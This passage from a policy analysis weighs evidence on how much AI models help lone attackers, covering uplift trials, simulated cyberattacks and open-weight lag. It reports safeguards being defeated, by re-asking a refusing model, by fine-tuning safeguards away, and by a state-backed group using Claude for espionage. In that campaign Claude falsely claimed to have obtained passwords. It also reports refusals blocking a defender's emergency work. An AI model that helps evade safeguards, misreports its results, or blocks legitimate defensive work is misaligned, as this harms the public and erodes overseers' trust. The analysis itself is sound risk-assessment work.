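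Kapoor and Narayanan offer a political explanation for the neglect of resilience. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and companies to act together over several years, which the American government does badly. A president acting alone can quickly restrict a few AI companies. This explains why restriction is tempting, but it also counts against their own proposal, because if the government is as slow as they believe, the defences may not exist when dangerous models become common. They reply that restriction without resilience would be worse, since a single advance that made training cheaper could then defeat the only protection.

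Governments could reduce that risk by pairing each restriction with work on defences. When a developer holds back a dangerous capability, an authority could identify the targets most exposed to it, give their defenders money and access to it, and track how many have made the repairs they need. The developer would then have evidence about whether a wider release was safe, and the authority would know which organisations still needed help when the restriction failed.

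## How much do current AI systems add to what one person can do?

Restrictions take a useful tool away from honest people, and stronger defences use money that hospitals and governments could spend on something else. How much of either is justified depends partly on uplift. If a model provides little uplift, holding it back prevents few attacks. If it lets someone with no training do the work of an expert team, the N in the misuse formula grows from a few specialists to nearly everyone who can use the model.

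### Knowing and doing

Uplift is hard to measure because the change in a person's performance has to be "attributable to AI access", in the words of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Someone who succeeds with a model might have succeeded with a search engine, so researchers need a second group that does the same task without the model. Assigning people to the groups at random makes it unlikely that one group is much more able than the other.

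Until recently, few developers ran human uplift trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Anthropic's model Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

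Producing a plan is much easier than producing a weapon, and answering a test question is easier still. A model's own test score is also a poor guide to how much it helps a beginner. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about solving problems in virology experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts who took parts of it scored 22% on average, novices with AI models scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices did much worse than the models they could have copied from, perhaps because they did not know what to ask or which answers to trust.

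AI helps novices more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. That is a large gain, but the tasks did not include laboratory work such as keeping cells alive.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

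*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on practical work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

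The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21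 of them.

### What nine successes can show

With only nine successes across both groups, luck has a large effect on the result. If three more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 9.1%, and AI would have appeared to raise success by more than a third. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

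The researchers planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people finished. At the rate they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not originally planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that the true effect was positive. This is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would provide, because researchers who choose a method after seeing the results may favour one that finds an effect.

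The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists. If they could, dozens of people in the AI group would have finished. But the trial cannot show that AI added nothing.

About one novice in 15 finished with only the internet, even though the trial provided a laboratory that was already built, stocked and paid for. Real attackers would have to obtain the materials and equipment themselves and connect the steps, some of which the trial had simplified. Their chance of success would probably be far lower, although they might keep trying for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

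The misuse formula shows how much an uplift of this size could matter. In an earlier example, 10 million people had access, one in a million attempted an attack each year, and one attempt in a hundred succeeded, so the chance of at least one successful attack was about 10% a year.

| If AI multiplies the success rate by | Yearly chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.74 (bottom of the interval) | about 7% |
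| 1 (no effect) | about 10% |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | about 13% |
| 2.62 (top of the interval) | about 23% |

Even the highest figure is well short of a transformation, but a regulator could reasonably care about a doubling of risk. The table assumes that the effect on one laboratory task carries over to a whole attack. The effect on a whole attack could be larger, because gains multiply across steps. If three steps each become 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole chain becomes 2.9 times as likely to succeed. However, the trial provides little evidence of this, since its pooled estimate for the three core tasks is only 1.32.

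### Why the novices failed

The novices' failures have two main explanations, which lead to different forecasts. The first is that they lacked tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If this is right, improving written advice would help only slowly. The trial offers some support for this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

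The second explanation is that the advice was wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined participants' conversations with the models and found frequent errors. It concluded that missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025.

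The trial's result may already be out of date if wrong advice was a large part of the problem. But Rodriguez and colleagues tested only advice, and a beginner with correct instructions can still contaminate the cells. No public trial seems to have tested novices in a laboratory with a 2026 model, which would settle whether the result still holds.

### Newer trials, on paper

Other recent trials stop at the planning stage. The largest is reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken at least one college course in a relevant science. The participants wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with only a search engine and others with an unnamed model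 not yet released. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model.

Gupta and colleagues set a strict standard for material uplift. The model had to improve a score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who used it from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan.

Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift. Yet the experts rated the model's teaching as expert-quality in 19% of the biological plans and 68% of the radiological ones. Expert-quality teaching therefore did not reliably lead to a better plan, much as high test scores did not lead to success in the laboratory.

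The graders also estimated how likely the AI-assisted plans were to end with someone delivering the weapon. Their lower average estimate was 23% for the radiological plans and 7% for the biological ones. The graders based these estimates only on the written plans, since nobody carried out any part of them. The developer later added safeguards and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A radiological attacker would still need a strong radioactive source, which licensing is supposed to prevent them from getting.

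### What Anthropic finds in its own models

Anthropic has run smaller trials on its 2026 models and published its conclusions in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. The company was judging its own products, although outside experts did some of the testing and grading.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 (2026) describes a chemical trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, but making an agent in quantity would still have required trained chemists. In a biological exercise, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift for most steps, but every team's plan had at least one critical gap.

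The result that worried the company most came from a defensive task. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outperformed every pair with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

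The exercise had no group without AI, so the graders could only guess how much time it saved. It also had only three pairs on each side. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, with five pairs, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Both results suggest that the model closes much of the gap between one trained biologist and another, but neither exercise included an untrained person.

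Anthropic's April card describes an earlier trial in which people wrote a virology protocol, a set of laboratory instructions, with help from Mythos Preview, the model before Mythos 5. According to *Section 2*, an outsider's notes on that card, their protocols had 4.3 critical failures on average, and none was complete. The average was 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with its successor, Opus 4.6, so the number of failures did not fall steadily, but it was lowest with Mythos Preview.

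As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, its tier for significant help to people with basic technical training. It treats Opus 5 the same way, according to its July card. Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 passes that threshold. It concludes that neither Mythos model has reached CB-2, the tier for novel weapons, because the models make mistakes that only an expert would notice and rarely produce new ideas. It calls the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models.

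The group MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, encourages Anthropic to run more tests with people and conduct independent risk assessments. That seems right, since so much of the decision depends on a few small exercises.

According to the cards, people with more expertise get more out of the models. In Sandberg and Nelson's terms, current AI may help the few strong actors more than the many weak ones, which is a serious danger but not a bomb-in-a-box scenario.

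### A simulated network attack

A model can carry out a cyberattack as well as explain it, so researchers can test the model without a human participant. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network on which a full attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version did so in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Ten runs are too few to rank these models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five. Their finishing at all is more important than their ranking. If the steps are independent and equally hard, an attacker who completes a 32-step chain 30% of the time must get through each step about 96% of the time, which is close to the 95% rate of the strong actor in the earlier example.

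An attacker can also run a model repeatedly. If each run has a 30% chance of success, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of at least one success. But on a real network, a failed attempt may alert someone who then closes the way in. The simulation had no security staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so we can learn little from it about well-defended companies, and more about the small hospitals and local governments that have nobody watching their networks at night.

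The institute did not compare people with and without the model, so these results do not strictly measure uplift. That comparison hardly matters for people who know nothing about hacking, because they would have completed very few steps alone. It matters more that they might not be able to set up the model and its tools as well as the institute's experts did.

Later models such as GPT-6 Astra have gone further in the institute's tests, and AI agents have also broken into a real company's systems, at Hugging Face. But those agents ran inside OpenAI, with far more computing power than most individuals could afford.

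The strongest models also have safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, the public version of Mythos 5 did about as well at cyber tasks as an older, weaker model, because it routes such requests to that model. Anthropic describes its cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. A person's access to a model therefore limits what they can do at least as much as the model's ability does.

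### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

The best-known real case of misuse predates these models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations, and had got into a small number of them. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

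The case shows that attackers can already use a model for most of the work in a real campaign. It is weaker evidence about lone amateurs, because the operators were probably skilled and well funded, and could have hired more staff. The attackers also stole information, which is far less serious than mass harm. The estimate of how much of the work AI did comes from the company that sold the model, and outsiders could not easily check it.

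Anthropic was able to discover the campaign and close the accounts because the model ran on servers it could monitor.

### Bomb plots: skill and detection

Tests of uplift mostly measure whether AI makes an attacker more capable. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, suggests that AI could raise plotters' technical skill or could make them harder to detect, either by giving better advice on avoiding the police or by reducing their need to contact other people.

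Detection matters because the police already foil a large share of bomb plots. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of plotters can build a working device and that the police stop 80% of plots, whatever the plotter's skill. Then 8% of plots succeed.

| Change | Plots that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 50% of plotters can build a device, instead of 40% | 10% |
| The police stop 70% of plots, instead of 80% | 12% |
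| Both | 15% |

The same ten-point change does twice as much harm when it affects detection. This difference is larger when the police are better to begin with.

The same conversation with an AI model can add to a plotter's skill and lower the chance of being caught. Some plotters now get guidance over the internet from experienced terrorists, and GovAI sees parallels with what AI models can increasingly do, such as solving problems and adapting advice to the person. A human mentor may be under surveillance or be an informant. A plotter who replaced that mentor with an equally good model would gain no skill but would avoid a likely way of being caught, so a trial that graded only technical knowledge would show no uplift.

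GovAI supports the argument with a preliminary review of past cases. The review does not measure how much AI has changed detection so far, and the report has not had formal peer review. The planning trials offer some indirect support. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the model did not improve the science in the chemical plans but helped people revise the operational side, though the effect was just below the threshold. Testers of Mythos 5 also said it covered security problems a scientific expert would overlook.

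A model that runs on a company's servers may make an attacker easier to catch, since the company can notice a suspicious series of requests and tell the police. An open-weight model on a home computer also lets the attacker avoid asking other people for help, but it leaves no company with a record of the requests.

### The evidence for mass harm by one person

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the following five years. On average, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyber attacks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even with practical precautions. These estimates are opinions, and the category includes attacks by governments, so they cannot show whether an individual could do such damage.

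| Domain | Does the evidence support "one person, mass harm"? | What would strengthen the case |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Not for an untrained person. Trained people gain more | A laboratory trial in which novices with a current model finish much more often than novices without one |
| Chemistry | Weakly. AI improves plans, but production still needs skill | Evidence that non-chemists can produce an agent in quantity |
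| Radiological | For planning only, and with one model before its safeguards | Evidence that AI also helps people get past the controls on sources |
| Software | Partly. A model can carry out a long attack on an undefended network | Successful tests against active defenders, or real attacks by unskilled individuals |
| Bombs | Not for mass harm. More frequent smaller attacks are plausible | A fall in the share of plots that the police stop |

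Software comes closest to the bomb-in-a-box scenario because a model can do much of the work of attacking a computer network, as well as supply the knowledge. In biology, a person who receives perfect advice still has to do the work by hand, and most of the novices in the laboratory could not. The number of people who could mount a network attack therefore depends more on how many can run a capable model without its safeguards than on how many have the skill.

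## How long does a dangerous capability stay in few hands?

New AI capabilities usually appear first in closed models, whose developers keep the weights on their own servers. Some months later, another developer publishes the weights of a model that can do about as much. The time between the two releases is called the open-weight lag. During the lag, a few companies decide who may use the capability and can watch for misuse, but afterward anyone with suitable hardware can use it.

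### Estimates of the lag

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months. A year earlier it had estimated a lag of about a year, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*.

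The figure in months is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This may be because developers tune their models to tests they can see. A lag of four months on public tests could therefore be closer to eight in practice.

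The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts them four to seven months behind the frontier. Open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and a smaller set of simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On the 32-step network attack, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. It also warns against applying these figures to other capabilities.

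That warning is sensible, because the lag can differ between abilities, even for one model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also assessed GLM-5.2 and found that its cyber skills matched those of a closed model from February 2026, but its overall ability matched that of one from December 2025 (CAISI, 2026). These findings imply lags of about four months for cyber skills and six months for overall ability. There is no known comparable estimate for help with biological weapons.

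Other estimates for hacking are similar. The AI safety firm Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months in a study of models released up to February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's method to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. NIST estimates that the same model is only about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

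Lyptus also estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag therefore equals one doubling, so open models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

Observers disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is closing. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by 3% on benchmark scores after a DeepSeek release in September, down from 15% earlier in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the lag could instead grow to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting out chips in Asia and better protection against copying a model's outputs. A cautious regulator would plan for a lag of four months and not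 count on a longer one.

### Whether the jumps of April 2026 have spread

AISI says its July results cannot predict whether open models will match the large gains in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April. Later tests suggest that some of those gains spread quickly.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluates Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In July, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten runs, about three months after Mythos Preview. But it was much weaker at turning a known flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. On 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it never gained the ability to run its own code, while the best closed models did so on 20 on average.

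Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said in an interview that month for SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing exploits. By September, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. This is only one test, but Dennison's assessment was out of date within about two months.

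The gap is larger on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that in simulations by the evaluation company Vals, a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model about 81%. In the harder simulation, the DeepSeek model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model 27.

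Lower cost partly makes up for lower ability. An attempt with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's, so an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with OpenAI's. Even Kimi K3's 10% success rate would give a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent runs.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If a lag of four to nine months also applied to its abilities, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and June 2027. That range is extrapolated from weaker models, but network defenders can reasonably plan around it.

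### Routes of spread

Most capabilities spread because a developer chooses to publish a model. Capabilities can also spread in several other ways, some of which make it easier for the next developer to build a model it could publish.

**Theft.** Someone who copies a model's weights from the developer's servers gains the capability immediately, perhaps before the model is released. A spy agency would probably keep the copy to itself, but a criminal or a disgruntled employee might publish it. Sharing weights with many trusted people carries a similar risk. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and a copy appeared on a public forum about a week later.

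In **distillation**, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. According to Tom's Hardware, many observers believe that Chinese companies have made much of their progress this way, though several of the companies deny it. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and some developers hide their models' intermediate reasoning. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so restricting that access to vetted customers should slow distillation.

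**Better training methods** reduce the computation needed for a given ability, which also weakens chip controls. Further training can also make an existing model more capable. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3* uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from later training. In two months, it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another group with enough computing power could have tried the same thing. A model's abilities at release therefore do not limit what other people can later train it to do.

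Storing each number in a model less precisely compresses the file but usually makes the model less accurate. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They take up 640 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 160 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is still far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. A good gaming card can hold a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which needs about 15 gigabytes.

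Models that people can run at home catch up with the best closed models after a further lag, through compression and better small models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a study from August 2025 put this lag at a year or less. Attackers can shorten the wait by renting a server, but the company that owns it may notice what they are doing.

### How little computing power some harms need

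*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) studies models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and measures how large a model must be to reach a given score. This is not quite the same as measuring performance per unit of compute, because a developer may use a lot of compute to train a small model.

Puri collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of skills such as reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that scored above a given average and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. For an average of 35%, that size fell roughly tenfold in a year.

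The result applies to models of modest ability, since the best one on the leaderboard averaged only 52%. Puri also acknowledges that developers may tune models to do well on such tests without making the models more useful.

He then estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes. He started from real campaigns, including one around the Brexit referendum, and divided each into posts, images or seconds of speech. He measured the computation for each item on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied the uncertain quantities at random to get a range. One V100 or a powerful Apple desktop chip could handle much of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even the highest estimates.

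These are costs of producing material, so they do not show how many people it would deceive. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can run such campaigns successfully. As some support, he cites a study in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and another in which people recognised fake faces only about 60% of the time.

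The study gives good reason to worry about fraud and disinformation, but these only loosely match a bomb-in-a-box scenario, because most of their damage comes from many separate deceptions and so grows with the number of messages. The study does not show that a small model could help someone kill thousands of people in a single attack.

### Below the compute thresholds

By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a quarter of the EU's threshold and less than 3% of California's.

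Some much larger open models also fall below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's estimates show how poorly it can match ability:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch's index | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023, closed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025, closed) | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026, open) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No |

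Kimi K2.5 scored far above GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute, and its score's uncertainty range overlaps with GPT-5's. Epoch's compute estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b are also below 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can still place such a model in the stricter tier, but someone must first recognise that it belongs there.

Lowering the threshold enough to stop the harmful campaigns would block harmless work first. Puri measured ordinary tasks such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training recommendation systems, and each needed more computation than any of those campaigns.

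### Why developers publish, and why they cannot take it back

Users can run open-weight models without sending private data to another company, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them without fear that the developer will change or withdraw them. AISI says some safety research, including part of its own, needs access to the weights. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos told TIME that openness brings a wider and more diverse group of people into AI development. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large firms, often at a much lower price.

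Defenders benefit too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach by OpenAI's agents after American models' safeguards blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware group can.

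The Hugging Face case is good evidence that refusals can harm a defender in an emergency, but weaker evidence for publishing the most dangerous models. A closed model that vetted defenders could use without those refusals might have helped just as much, if Hugging Face had arranged access before the attack.

Developers cannot find and delete every copy of a published model, because people can share the file and run it offline. Releasing a corrected version leaves the old one in circulation, and users can remove safeguards with further training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI got it to comply without further training by asking again a few times. Licence terms offer little protection because the developer usually cannot see who is breaking them.

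A published model may become less dangerous with age, because it is less useful to attackers once defenders have repaired the flaws it can find. Such repairs are slow for old hospital equipment, and strengthening biological defences takes even longer.

### Measures short of withholding the weights

A developer can test a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. On the 23rd, AISI and CAISI reported in a preliminary assessment that the model was well below the frontier. They had no power to stop the release if they had found otherwise.

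Testers also have to consider what a model could do after users modify it. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology. It concluded that releasing the model might add only a small amount of biological risk, partly because another open model already performed about as well. That reasoning is fair for a single release, but if every developer used it, a series of small additions could lead to a dangerous model without any single decision looking reckless.

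A staged release gives a few people access first. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. The company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's lasting limits on their strongest cyber models. Z.ai accepts that it cannot control how people use or modify the model after publication.

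Two weeks may be enough to write a repair but is seldom enough for everyone to install it. Repairs can also help attackers. Researchers at Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The researchers did this for six Firefox releases. A better rule would end each stage when most exposed users have the repair, rather than on a fixed date.

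A third measure is to remove hazardous text from the training data. In 2025, researchers at the non-profit group EleutherAI and AISI trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The models showed no measured loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. But they could still use the same information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the internet.

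Filtering suits biology better than hacking because much of the dangerous biological knowledge is specialised, whereas a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what an attacker needs. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's cyber abilities grew faster than it expected as it added more late-stage training, although Axios reports that the company also trained the model specifically to find flaws.

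### Regulatory time and technical time

Canada's cargo programme took 150 months, from October 2012 to April 2025, to go from a pilot to a binding duty. That is between 21 and 38 times AISI's estimate of the lag. It is an extreme example, since several airlines were already sending their data voluntarily and officials had little reason to hurry. Other steps have taken much less time.

| Step | Time taken | Within four months? |
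|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI's preliminary test of Kimi K3 | 7 days from launch | Yes |
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | 22 days from release | Yes |
| Canada's cargo ban after the 2024 parcel fires | About 2 months | Yes |
| US DNA-screening policy | 11 months from publication to full effect | No |
| US policy on high-risk biology | 14 months from executive order to publication | No |
| EU powers to fine developers of general-purpose models | 24 months from the AI Act's entry into force | No |
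| Canada's cargo programme | 150 months from pilot to duty | No |

The quick steps used staff and powers that already existed. Canada could bar the parcels within weeks because it already regulated the airlines. Similarly, during a four-month lag, a government can test a model, warn the organisations most at risk, give them access to the model and help them install fixes. The government can also move a developer into a stricter tier if a law already provides for one.

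Several things have to be ready before the capability appears:

- legal authority to demand test results, incident reports or a delay
- trained testers with enough computing power and results from earlier models for comparison
- agreements that give those testers access before a release
- a list of the most exposed hospitals, utilities and public agencies, with someone at each who can act on a warning
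- defences that take years, such as better ventilation and replacements for old equipment.

Four months is short even for a prepared government. If testers need 22 days and software companies need another 30 to write fixes, about 68 of the 120 days remain for installing them. A government that starts only when an open model is released has none of the 120 days. GLM-5.2, for example, was already public when CAISI began assessing it.

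Preparation should therefore start when a closed model first shows the capability, or earlier if the developer gives notice. OpenAI said that Astra might be at the company's Critical level 27 days before the model's release began. Using such a warning to prepare for open models would also require rules that cover them. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly leaves them out, according to The Next Web.

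The Chinese government could order Z.ai to delay a release, but the American government could not easily do so. It could restrict American companies that host the model, but anyone could still download the weights from another country. The American government has much more control over how quickly American hospitals and utilities install repairs than over when the next foreign model's weights are released.

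## Can a regulator tell which AI systems are dangerous?

A government that can act within four months still has to know which models to act on, and a company that restricts access has to identify a few malicious customers among millions. These are different problems, but in both, the sorter can restrict something harmless or miss something dangerous.

### Compute and revenue as stand-ins for danger

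Most laws sort models by a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and roughly related to danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds based on such proxies as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls training compute a convenient but unreliable proxy for risk.

The EU's compute threshold is both too broad and too narrow, since it covers GPT-4 but misses the much more capable Kimi K2.5. In Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that many models were probably above the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached the frontier with less compute. A higher threshold would cover fewer of the weaker models but would also miss more of the strong ones. Regnier's answer was to adjust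 the threshold over time and add tests of capability.

Ranking models by training compute can put even one company's models in the wrong order of capability. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many tasks, including coding. A compute threshold between the two would have put the weaker model in the stricter tier. Better refinement after the main training run made GPT-5's gains possible. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI suggests that a developer using the new methods could spend $20 million on the main run and match a model that had $200 million of main training and $2 million of refinement. Epoch AI expected later models to use more compute again, so the ranking may become more accurate, but a regulator cannot count on that.

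In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) adds that a model can gain ability after training if it spends more computation on each answer. He suggests that a capability needing 10^26 operations of training might then need only 10^24, a hundredth as much. He would keep compute thresholds as a first filter and add controls where people use the model.

Even as a first filter, a compute threshold needs accurate figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it examined rely on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. The number of models to check is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, or about three to nine for each of the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit.

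A rule based on revenue alone makes both errors too. It would cover a profitable company with a harmless model and miss a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing, even if its model is very capable.

Any proxy also gives developers a reason to change what the regulator measures without reducing the danger. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) gives an example from farming. European rules on genetically modified crops applied to one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky.

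Wang and Barocas would use technical proxies only if rules about how AI is used are impractical, the technology could plausibly cause severe harm, and a rule based on the proxies would do more good than harm. A bomb-in-a-box scenario meets the first condition, since criminals ignore rules about use. The other two depend on how much the model adds to an attacker's abilities and how many harmless developers the rule would burden.

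### What capability tests get wrong

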